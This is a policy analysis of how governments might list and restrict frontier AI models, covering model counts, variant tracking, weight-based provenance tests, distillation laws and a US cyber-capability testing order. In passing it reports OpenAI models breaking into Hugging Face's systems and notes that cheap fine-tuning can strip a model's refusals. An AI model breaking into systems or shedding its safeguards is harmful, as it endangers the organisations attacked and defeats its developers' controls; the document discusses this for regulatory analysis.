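The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a much higher standard than the one Lutnick had to meet. The bill requires a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The flaws in the Amazon report would probably not have qualified. Anthropic's point that other models could find them would have only partly helped its case. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", but the bill's separate exception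 for public information does not apply if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind.

The power would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so the power would not cover a small model that was good at breaking into computers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill in committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

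Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the means to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports concern that businesses that depend on a model could then lose it suddenly.

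Days before the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed letting the government block risky training as well, and making risk assessments and outside testing mandatory. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit because large companies can afford mandatory testing more easily than new ones.

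Kessler raised a different objection to new rules in his July testimony, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Acting by letter rather than by new rules helps officials respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but developers can't tell in advance what will trigger the next letter.

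All of these powers act on the developer, so for an open-weight model they have to be used before release. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. But the developer could publish the report on the same day as the weights, too late for an order to stop people from downloading them.

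## How quickly would a list of AI models go out of date?

How quickly a list would go out of date depends mainly on whether it has to name variants. Developers release perhaps eight models a year that take the lead on general benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and an agency that listed each one within two weeks would usually have none waiting to be listed. But people publish about 200 variants of a single open-weight family, Alibaba's Qwen, every day, and no agency could name them all. Even a complete list would become less effective over time, as unlisted models matched the abilities of the listed ones.

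### New models each year

Epoch AI, a research group, produces the usual count of important models. The count includes any model that is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI report, uses this count and gives 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. A regulator could keep up with that many models, especially as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95.

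Even so, the people who keep the count add some models late. The chapter used data as of 12 February 2026, which showed 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. Its web page, also from Stanford HAI, gives 59 and 35. Six weeks after the year ended, the specialists had apparently missed about 15% of the two countries' models, even though they didn't need to make legal findings or take public comments.

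Most notable models are not the best available when they are released. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, a repost of one person's tracker, lists a release every 4.3 days in 2025 and 55 more by the end of July 2026. Only 27 of the tracked models took the outright benchmark lead, or seven or eight a year. The tracker is an informal source, but the gap between the two rates is so large that it would remain despite some errors.

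Counts based on training compute grow faster, because the threshold stays where it is while companies buy more chips. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give these median totals:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 30 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | – |

The first two columns of figures come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). It gives a total of 165 models above 10²⁵ for the end of 2028 and a growth rate for each year, and the earlier totals are calculated from these. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030. Both forecasts are very uncertain. For the start of 2027, Epoch AI's figures range from about 10 models above 10²⁶ in its cautious scenario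 to about 80 in its aggressive one.

The forecast for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ has held up fairly well so far. The forecasting model gave a total of 23 AI models for the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24, although this was a check against past data, not a prediction. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and 22 more that might have exceeded the threshold, which made a total of 45 by the end of that year plausible.

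The forecasts for 10²⁶ look too high, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models with estimates above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. It also puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, which brings the total to three. One reason is that OpenAI used less computation for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to improve a model after its initial training. But several models on Epoch AI's list have no estimate, and the leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to confirm how many models exceed 10²⁶.

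A shortage of chips will not limit the number of models above the lower threshold for long. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the EU's threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, could do dozens of training runs of that size at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

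### Variants by the thousand

All of these counts leave out variants. Epoch AI, for example, treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Most published variants are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It held 2.43 million public model repositories (folders of model files) at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million about seven months later, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own report. That is a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day.

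People modify Qwen more than any other model family. According to Constellation Research, the same report counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more added each day. At that rate, Qwen's users publish 131 variants in about 16 hours, which matches the number of drugs the DEA has named in temporary orders since 1985.

Counts of the models derived from Alibaba's models vary. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 derivatives. An earlier count by Hugging Face (2026) found 113,000 models based on Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. An agency that wanted to list the variants of one family would first have to define a variant, and its definition could roughly double the number of models to list.

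A model can also be several generations removed from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models as family trees and finds long lines of descendants, including some models made by merging two or more parents. About 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps away from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). It is also not always clear whether a model is a variant or a new flagship. For example, most of the American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese ones.

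### Which variants matter

The raw count of variants greatly overstates the problem, since most add no dangerous ability. For example, 28,531 of the Qwen derivatives are the same models converted to GGUF, a file format that people use to run models on their own computers. A list of models could cover format conversions with one general sentence, just as a drug order covers the salts of the drug it names.

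Researchers who study open models already filter which ones they count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 main models. It counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads, and it leaves out conversions. Spam still got through and distorted the report's figures for June 2024.

Size is a more useful filter for security. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads on Hugging Face, and many of them do simple jobs such as sorting text. If a model cannot find a serious software flaw, its variants usually cannot either, unless somebody has trained them to do so.

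Popularity is a much worse filter, because a criminal group needs only one copy of one model. Ignoring models with fewer than 200 downloads would exclude about 86% of the models on Hugging Face. A variant with its safeguards removed could be more dangerous than the most popular model on the site, even if only three people had ever downloaded it.

So the number of new models that would need listing lies somewhere between the few flagship releases and the 200 variants a day, and nobody has measured it. To illustrate, if one Qwen variant in 1,000 added a dangerous ability or removed an important safeguard, an agency would have about 71 a year to list. It would have to test or screen all of the roughly 71,000 variants released that year to find them.

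### How many models are missing at any moment

The number of qualifying models that a list does not yet include is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time it takes to list one:

unlisted models = arrivals per year × listing delay in years

If listing always takes three months, the list is missing only the models that arrived in the last three months. With eight arrivals a year, that is 8 × ¼ = 2 models on an average day.

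The table applies the formula to three delays. Two weeks is how long a company has to notify the European Commission that its model has crossed the EU threshold. Three months is about half the time the DEA now takes for the formal steps of a temporary order. Two years is roughly how long it took to list the opioid N-desethyl etonitazene after it was first detected in the US.

| What the list must name | Arrivals per year | Missing after two weeks' delay | Three months | Two years |
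|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that take the benchmark lead | 8 | 0.3 | 2 | 16 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations | 17 | 0.7 | 4 | 34 |
| Models above 10²⁵ operations | 32 | 1.2 | 8 | 64 |
| One Qwen variant in 1,000 | 71 | 2.7 | 18 | 142 |
| Every Qwen variant | 71,000 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 142,000 |

The rates for the two compute thresholds are the increases forecast for 2026. The two-year column is probably too low, because the number of new models above the thresholds is forecast to grow each year. The forecast increase in models above 10²⁶ from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 is 57, compared with 34 in the table.

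Adding models quickly is enough to keep a list of flagship models useful. With eight new models a year and a 14-day delay in listing each, the list lacks an average of 0.3 models. If the delays don't overlap, one model is missing for about 112 days of the year and the list is complete for the other 253. With a two-year delay, the list would be nearly useless because it would lack the last 16 models to lead the field.

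An agency could avoid even a two-week delay by listing a model before its release. Underground chemists don't tell the DEA what they are about to sell, but a company training a flagship model knows its plans months ahead, and the government can require it to share them. US officials reportedly tested Fable 5 before Anthropic released it, so this kind of early contact is practical.

Faster listing cannot solve the problem of variants. To keep the average number of unlisted Qwen variants below one, an agency would have to add each new one within about seven minutes. Software could copy names from Hugging Face into a register that quickly, but no one would have judged whether the models were dangerous.

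The formula also assumes that the agency can handle as many models as arrive. Suppose it could evaluate five a year, about the pace of the DEA's permanent rules on fentanyl relatives. With 17 arrivals a year, its backlog would grow by 12 a year, and each new model would wait longer than the last. To keep up, the agency would need more evaluators or a higher threshold that let fewer models in; shorter notice periods would not help.

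### When other models catch up

Even a complete list can fail if people can get the same ability from a model that is not on it. Open-weight models have not been far behind the best closed ones. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) described Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 as closing in on American frontier models released only months earlier. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026.

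Those comparisons measure general ability, and the second predates the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. A model can be close to the leader on average but far behind in one field.

The evidence about security work is thin. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison tests, but only on flaws that Anthropic called minor and already known. A harder test would give each model a large program with no hint of where to look, and score it only on flaws that nobody had reported. Finding a mistake among a million lines of code is much harder than recognising it in a short piece.

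Hugging Face provided a less formal test after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in the summer of 2026. Its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. An unrestricted model was therefore already good enough for one serious security job, though GLM-5.2 may not have been able to carry out the attack itself, since understanding an attack takes less skill than inventing one.

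How soon a model can run on a single home computer depends on its size. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes a way of storing such a model at 1.125 bits per weight while keeping about 90% of its measured ability. This reduces it to 3.8 gigabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. Compressed versions can appear soon after a release. Tencent published Hy3, which has 299 billion parameters, on 2 July 2026, and official compressed copies came out within eleven days.

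The strongest open-weight models are still too big for a laptop. In 2026, each month's largest Chinese release had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Even if compression to 1.125 bits per weight worked on them, these models would need 106 to 391 gigabytes. Their size keeps casual users from running them, but a criminal group can rent a server that is large enough.

Getting the same result from a rented AI model is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. The estimate is for general benchmarks, and the cost of finding software flaws may fall faster or slower. If it falls at a similar rate, hobbyists will be able to afford abilities that only well-funded groups could afford when a model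 was new, before a two-year listing process ends.

An entry on the list is therefore useful only until an unlisted model catches up. Suppose an unlisted rival matches a listed model six months after the listed model's release. If the agency lists the original within two weeks, it restricts the ability for about five and a half months. If listing takes three months, the restriction works for three months, and if it takes two years, the restriction has no effect. Adding the rival to the list would extend the effect, but only if the rival is a hosted model whose provider is within the government's reach.

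Restricting the American original may do little to slow its rivals. Rai reports that export controls, including the one on Fable 5, did not appear to be holding back Chinese developers. The Fable 5 control lasted only 18 days, which is far too short to affect the training of a large model, so it is weak evidence about what a longer restriction would do.

### The cost of another copy

An underground chemist could invent a new relative of fentanyl cheaply, but every further batch took more chemicals, more work and another risk of arrest. A frontier model, by contrast, is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes about 30 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second, and the full weights of Hy3 take about 80 minutes.

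This makes the list of original flagship models easier to maintain than a list of drugs, since few organisations can afford to build new ones. It also makes listing a model late much less useful if its weights are open. Banning a drug that has been on sale for a year can still limit supply, because users consume what exists and somebody has to make more. Using a model does not use it up, so if its weights have been public for a year, the people who want them already have them and no longer need the developer.

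Two weeks is too long to wait before listing an open-weight model. By 16 July, two weeks after Hy3's release, Hugging Face had counted 11,800 downloads from Tencent's own page. Fewer people probably had a copy, since Lambert and Brand note that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including automatic and repeated ones. But each of those people could pass the model on, and listing Hy3 that day would not have removed any existing copies.

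## Could a "substantially similar" test catch fine-tuned and distilled models?

A test based on descent from a listed model could catch fine-tuned variants, because researchers can now show statistically that one set of weights came from another. Distilled models are harder to catch, since they need not share any weights with the original. A model that another company trained independently to the same level of capability would escape the test. Existing laws don't test for descent and mostly depend instead on how much computation the modifier used, which exempts almost all fine-tuning.

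The Analogue Act compares an unlisted drug with a listed one in structure and in effect. For AI models, capability can take the place of effect. Structure is harder to translate because two models can have the same arrangement of layers but very different abilities. Descent, meaning whether somebody made one model from another, is a better substitute. It is a historical fact, whereas the similarity of two molecules is a matter of degree, and chemists can reasonably disagree about it.

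The uploader's own statement is the easiest evidence of a model's descent to get. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the base model they started from, and researchers use these entries to draw family trees. But nobody checks most of the entries, and a person trying to avoid a restriction would leave the entry blank or falsify it. An agency would need a test that works without that person's cooperation.

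### Testing the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test for anyone who has both sets of weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers. A developer who fine-tunes starts with another model's finished weights, and traces of the original random start survive. The test pairs each computing unit in a layer of one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, the partners sit in corresponding positions. In unrelated models, the pairing looks like a random shuffle. A standard formula, Spearman's rank correlation, measures the difference:

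r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. A perfect correspondence gives r = 1, and a random shuffle gives a value near 0. The test converts r into a p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely, and combines the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. They identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values too small for a computer to represent. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

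Such small p-values matter because an agency would have to search many models. Suppose it compared one listed model with the nearly three million on Hugging Face, and the test worked equally well on all of them. A cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly flag about 30,000 unrelated models. Lowering the cut-off to one in a billion would probably eliminate these false matches, and the test would still have caught the 69 related pairs.

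The test can also detect descent after a lot of further training. It still linked Llemma to its parent, Llama 2, after Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. It also worked after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues could match the layers of two small Llama 3.2 models to those of the larger Llama 3.1 model that Meta had pruned to make them. They also found the shared parts in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid that took some of its layers from a Mistral model. These results don't show whether the test would detect descent in a model made by averaging the weights of two parents, which is another common way to merge models.

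The simplest version of the test works only if the two models have the same architecture and nobody has tried to disguise the weights. A second version is meant for models with different architectures or disguised weights, and it still recognised the parent model after researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. A defence lawyer would probably challenge this version because its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, although it behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs.

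Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests correctly classified them as unrelated. Comparing models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were from each other. Judge Gorsuch made a similar point about drugs in *Makkar*, holding that a similar effect does not prove a similar structure.

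### Testing the answers

An investigator can't always get the weights of a hosted model and may have to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sends random prompts to the suspect model and its supposed parent, then counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models' outputs sometimes match too, so the method checks whether the match rate is higher than an unrelated model would produce. *Stemma* (2026) uses the original model's next-word probabilities to build its test questions, but needs only ordinary text from the suspect model. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, which is reasonable when checking whether a customer has kept to a licence but much less so when trying to catch a criminal.

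*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on memorization instead. A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and its descendants inherit this pattern. The original developer takes a sample of its training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If the later examples are consistently more probable, the suspect model probably descends from the original. The false-alarm rate is exact as long as the developer shuffled its data before training.

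The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower. They could also work from text alone, without access to the model that wrote it. One method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the investigator has to repeat the last part of the original training run several times. Another takes less computation but needs several hundred thousand tokens. All the methods require the original training data in the right order, so an agency would depend on the developer of the listed model.

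Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release, such as by training the model to memorise a random string that its descendants may repeat. This doesn't help with models that are already public. Kuditipudi and colleagues add that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which are statistical patterns that developers build into a model's text.

### How the law treats a modified model

The EU's AI Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), modifiers become "providers", with a provider's legal duties, only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

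The threshold is relative because the same extra training data takes more computation on a larger model. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, more than six times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. In this example, that is 20 times lower than the cutoff for modifiers who know the figure, so those who don't can become providers with much less compute. The European Commission (2025) accepted that few modifications would meet the criterion at first and called it "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

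California counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but this matters mainly to the original developer. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 1% more computing power has not used that much. The original developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version, but it sets the criteria for what counts as substantial in its own safety framework.

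The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models made by distilling a frontier model, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed amendments removing the clause on 27 March 2026, so it never took effect.

The most developed rule was in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to consider harm from both a model and its "derivatives". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The law firm Pillsbury says that a copy fine-tuned with more operations than that, at a cost above $10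 million, would have counted as a new covered model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that an earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at 25% of the original compute. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a variant would have counted as a new model at 5 × 10²⁵ operations under that draft and at 3 × 10²⁵ under the final bill. The EU's figure is higher than either. Nobody seems to have a scientific reason for preferring one of these numbers.

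The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not on published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

### Cheap changes with large effects

The EU's one-third criterion assumes that a small amount of extra training leaves a model's risk largely unchanged. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

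But compute measures only the amount of training. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the modification is about 550,000 times too small to meet the EU criterion. Yet that many examples could be enough to weaken the model's refusals.

Some changes to a model require no training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, so a rule based on training compute would treat them alike. An early version of SB 1047 dealt with this better. Its definition of a modification included removing safeguards, giving the model tools or data, and combining it with other software, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

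The EU's assumption is more plausible for raw ability. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can bring out skills a model already has, but it is unlikely to teach a weak model to find new flaws in a large program. If the original provider tested the model with its safeguards off, that assessment should already cover much of what a cheap fine-tune could bring out. If it did not, the EU guidelines do not clearly require anyone else to check.

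The European Commission could still act against a dangerous modification that used little compute, because the legal standard is significant change and the threshold of one-third of the original compute is only indicative. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed that threshold, which is likely to give them a different impression.

### Four models and one listed original

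Suppose a government lists an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Four other models then appear:

- a compressed copy, which stores the same weights in fewer bits
- a version that somebody fine-tuned for security work with another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the original amount
- a smaller model that another company distilled from the original's answers, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations in all
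- an equally capable model that a third company trained independently, with better methods and only 8 × 10²⁵ operations

The table shows whether a rule based on descent would restrict each model, and who would have duties under three other rules. It assumes that all the companies sell in the EU and meet the laws' other conditions.

| Model | Restricted by descent? | EU guidelines | California's law | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
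|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Yes | Original provider only | Original developer only | Original developer |
| Security fine-tune | Yes | Original provider only | Original developer only | Original developer |
| Distilled model | Disputed | Its maker, with ordinary duties | Nobody | Nobody |
| Independent equal | No | Its maker, with systemic-risk duties | Nobody | Nobody |

The compressed copy should be easy to identify because its weights are rounded versions of the original weights, and a list could cover it the same way as a format conversion.

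A rule based on descent could cover the security fine-tune, whose maker would have no duties under the EU guidelines or California's law. A weight test should easily detect that descent, since Llemma's extra training was nearly 40 times larger as a share of the original training.

The same sensitivity would make a descent rule too broad. It would catch a version fine-tuned to write children's stories as well as one fine-tuned to break into computers. It could also catch a tiny model pruned from the original, even if it could no longer find software flaws. A list based on descent would therefore need a way to remove harmless variants, which the US ban on fentanyl relatives still lacks.

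A model developed independently that matches a listed model's abilities falls outside a descent rule, as nitazenes fall outside the US fentanyl class. Even a perfectly accurate test of descent cannot catch it, because it has no connection with the listed model. In the EU, its maker would have systemic-risk duties because the model's own training passed 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how similar its abilities were to the listed model's.

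### Is a distilled model a descendant?

Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, which fits their aim of tracing weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues ask more broadly whether a model is statistically independent of the original training run, and a distilled model that learned from its teacher's answers is not. But the models in their main experiment were fine-tunes, and a distilled model might carry a much weaker trace.

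The law has been no more consistent. New York's original clause treated a distilled model as a kind of descendant, but only for large developers, which Cooley describes as companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The act could therefore have failed to cover a start-up that distilled one dangerous model.

Under the EU guidelines, a company distilling a model must count the computation used to train the student model and to produce any private training data, including answers it threw away. It does not have to count the computation used to train the teacher model.

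Huxiu's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that about 24,000 fake accounts had made 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, apparently to train a rival. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, the answers took 2 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ = 3.2 × 10²² operations, about 0.3% of the EU threshold. The original developer might have used thousands of times more computation to develop the abilities that such a campaign could pass on.

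The research institute FIZ Karlsruhe had raised the problem before the guidelines appeared. Its *GPAI Consultation* pointed out that distillation can make a small model perform very well, citing Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model that Meta built to teach smaller ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting everything a developer spends on a project. Meta would then have to count Behemoth when it measured the smaller models. But the principle would not clearly cover a company that distils a competitor's model, because the competitor paid to train it.

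A law that treated distilled models as descendants would have to set a minimum amount of distillation, or it could make nearly every new model a descendant of every popular older one. AI-written text is now all over the internet, so a developer can train on some of it without intending to copy anyone. The Commission leaves publicly accessible AI-written data out of the count partly because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

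### Bills against distillation

Congress is considering distillation mainly as theft. In a student opinion article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Huxiu reported in July that the House had already passed it, and that the bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders. Hansen also wants the government to put Chinese laboratories that distil American models on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology.

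Supporters of a new law argue that existing laws are a poor fit. Huxiu explains that the United States can rarely prosecute people abroad under its computer fraud law. Under US trade secrets law, a company would have to show that particular answers from its model gave a rival model particular abilities, which is very hard to prove. Better tests of whether one model was derived from another might help with that proof.

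Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. That will be difficult, because companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the technique is the same with or without permission.

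Both bills apply according to who distilled a model and how they got access, so neither approach would work well as the basis for an access tier. A model that an American company distilled with permission could be just as good at breaking into computers as one that a Chinese company distilled through fake accounts. The bills may slow the spread of abilities to foreign laboratories, but they don't determine who may use the resulting models.

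### Who could know in advance?

Developers who train a model from scratch would know most clearly whether a descent rule covered them, because they know which weights they started from. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Descent through weights does well on both criteria, but descent through distillation does badly because a developer may not know where all of its training text came from.

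People who modify a model depend on what earlier modifiers disclosed. Someone could fine-tune a model three generations removed from a listed one, with a false entry for its base model. Punishing that person would be unfair, so a descent rule would need a knowledge requirement like the one the Supreme Court set in *McFadden*. Prosecutors would have to show that the modifier knew the model was restricted or knew it came from the listed one.

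An agency could reduce the uncertainty by checking weights on request. A modifier would submit a model before publishing it, and the agency would compare it with every listed model and reply yes or no. If a listed model was hosted, its developer could run the comparison without handing over the weights. This would give much better notice than the Analogue Act, under which sellers can't find out which drugs the government considers analogues. A weight check would not help someone who wanted to distil a model, because the answer would depend on where the training data came from.

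Users of a hosted service have the least information. They see a product name and some answers, but not the weights or training data. They could compare the answers with the listed model's if they still had access to it. A descent rule could fairly hold them responsible only if the provider had told them which model the service was built on.

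## Can AI models be classified by what they can do?

An agency can classify AI models by testing how well they break into computers, but a model's score depends on the tools and budget the testers give it, and the score can change after release. The US government adopted this approach in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. Its test and threshold are secret, and its testing programme reportedly leaves out open-weight models. A capability test also can't show whether users will exploit flaws or repair them, because the same skill can find flaws for either purpose.

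### What the order set up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model's name and training compute don't matter in themselves, much as Britain's 2016 drug law ignores a drug's chemistry.

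The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks with getting the shorter window, keeping the scheme voluntary, and limiting it to advanced models.

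The order tests for only one kind of danger. Rosen and O'Brien, researchers at a policy institute, ask in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that the definition also cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. They also want the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. The access window is counted back from a planned release, so it might never open for a model that a company keeps for its own use.

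### The framework since August

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not published the framework in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

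Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models under agreed security terms, and that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. That wording would allow open-weight models to be tested before release. But the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

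A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach Chinese developers, but it could reach American ones before they released weights that nobody could recall. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy. On the day developers learned of it, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

It is unclear how much testing the programme has done. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but he named no company that had provided an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. At the end of September President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino,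 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### GPT-5.6 and the first approved customers

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave the most powerful version, Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restricted release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

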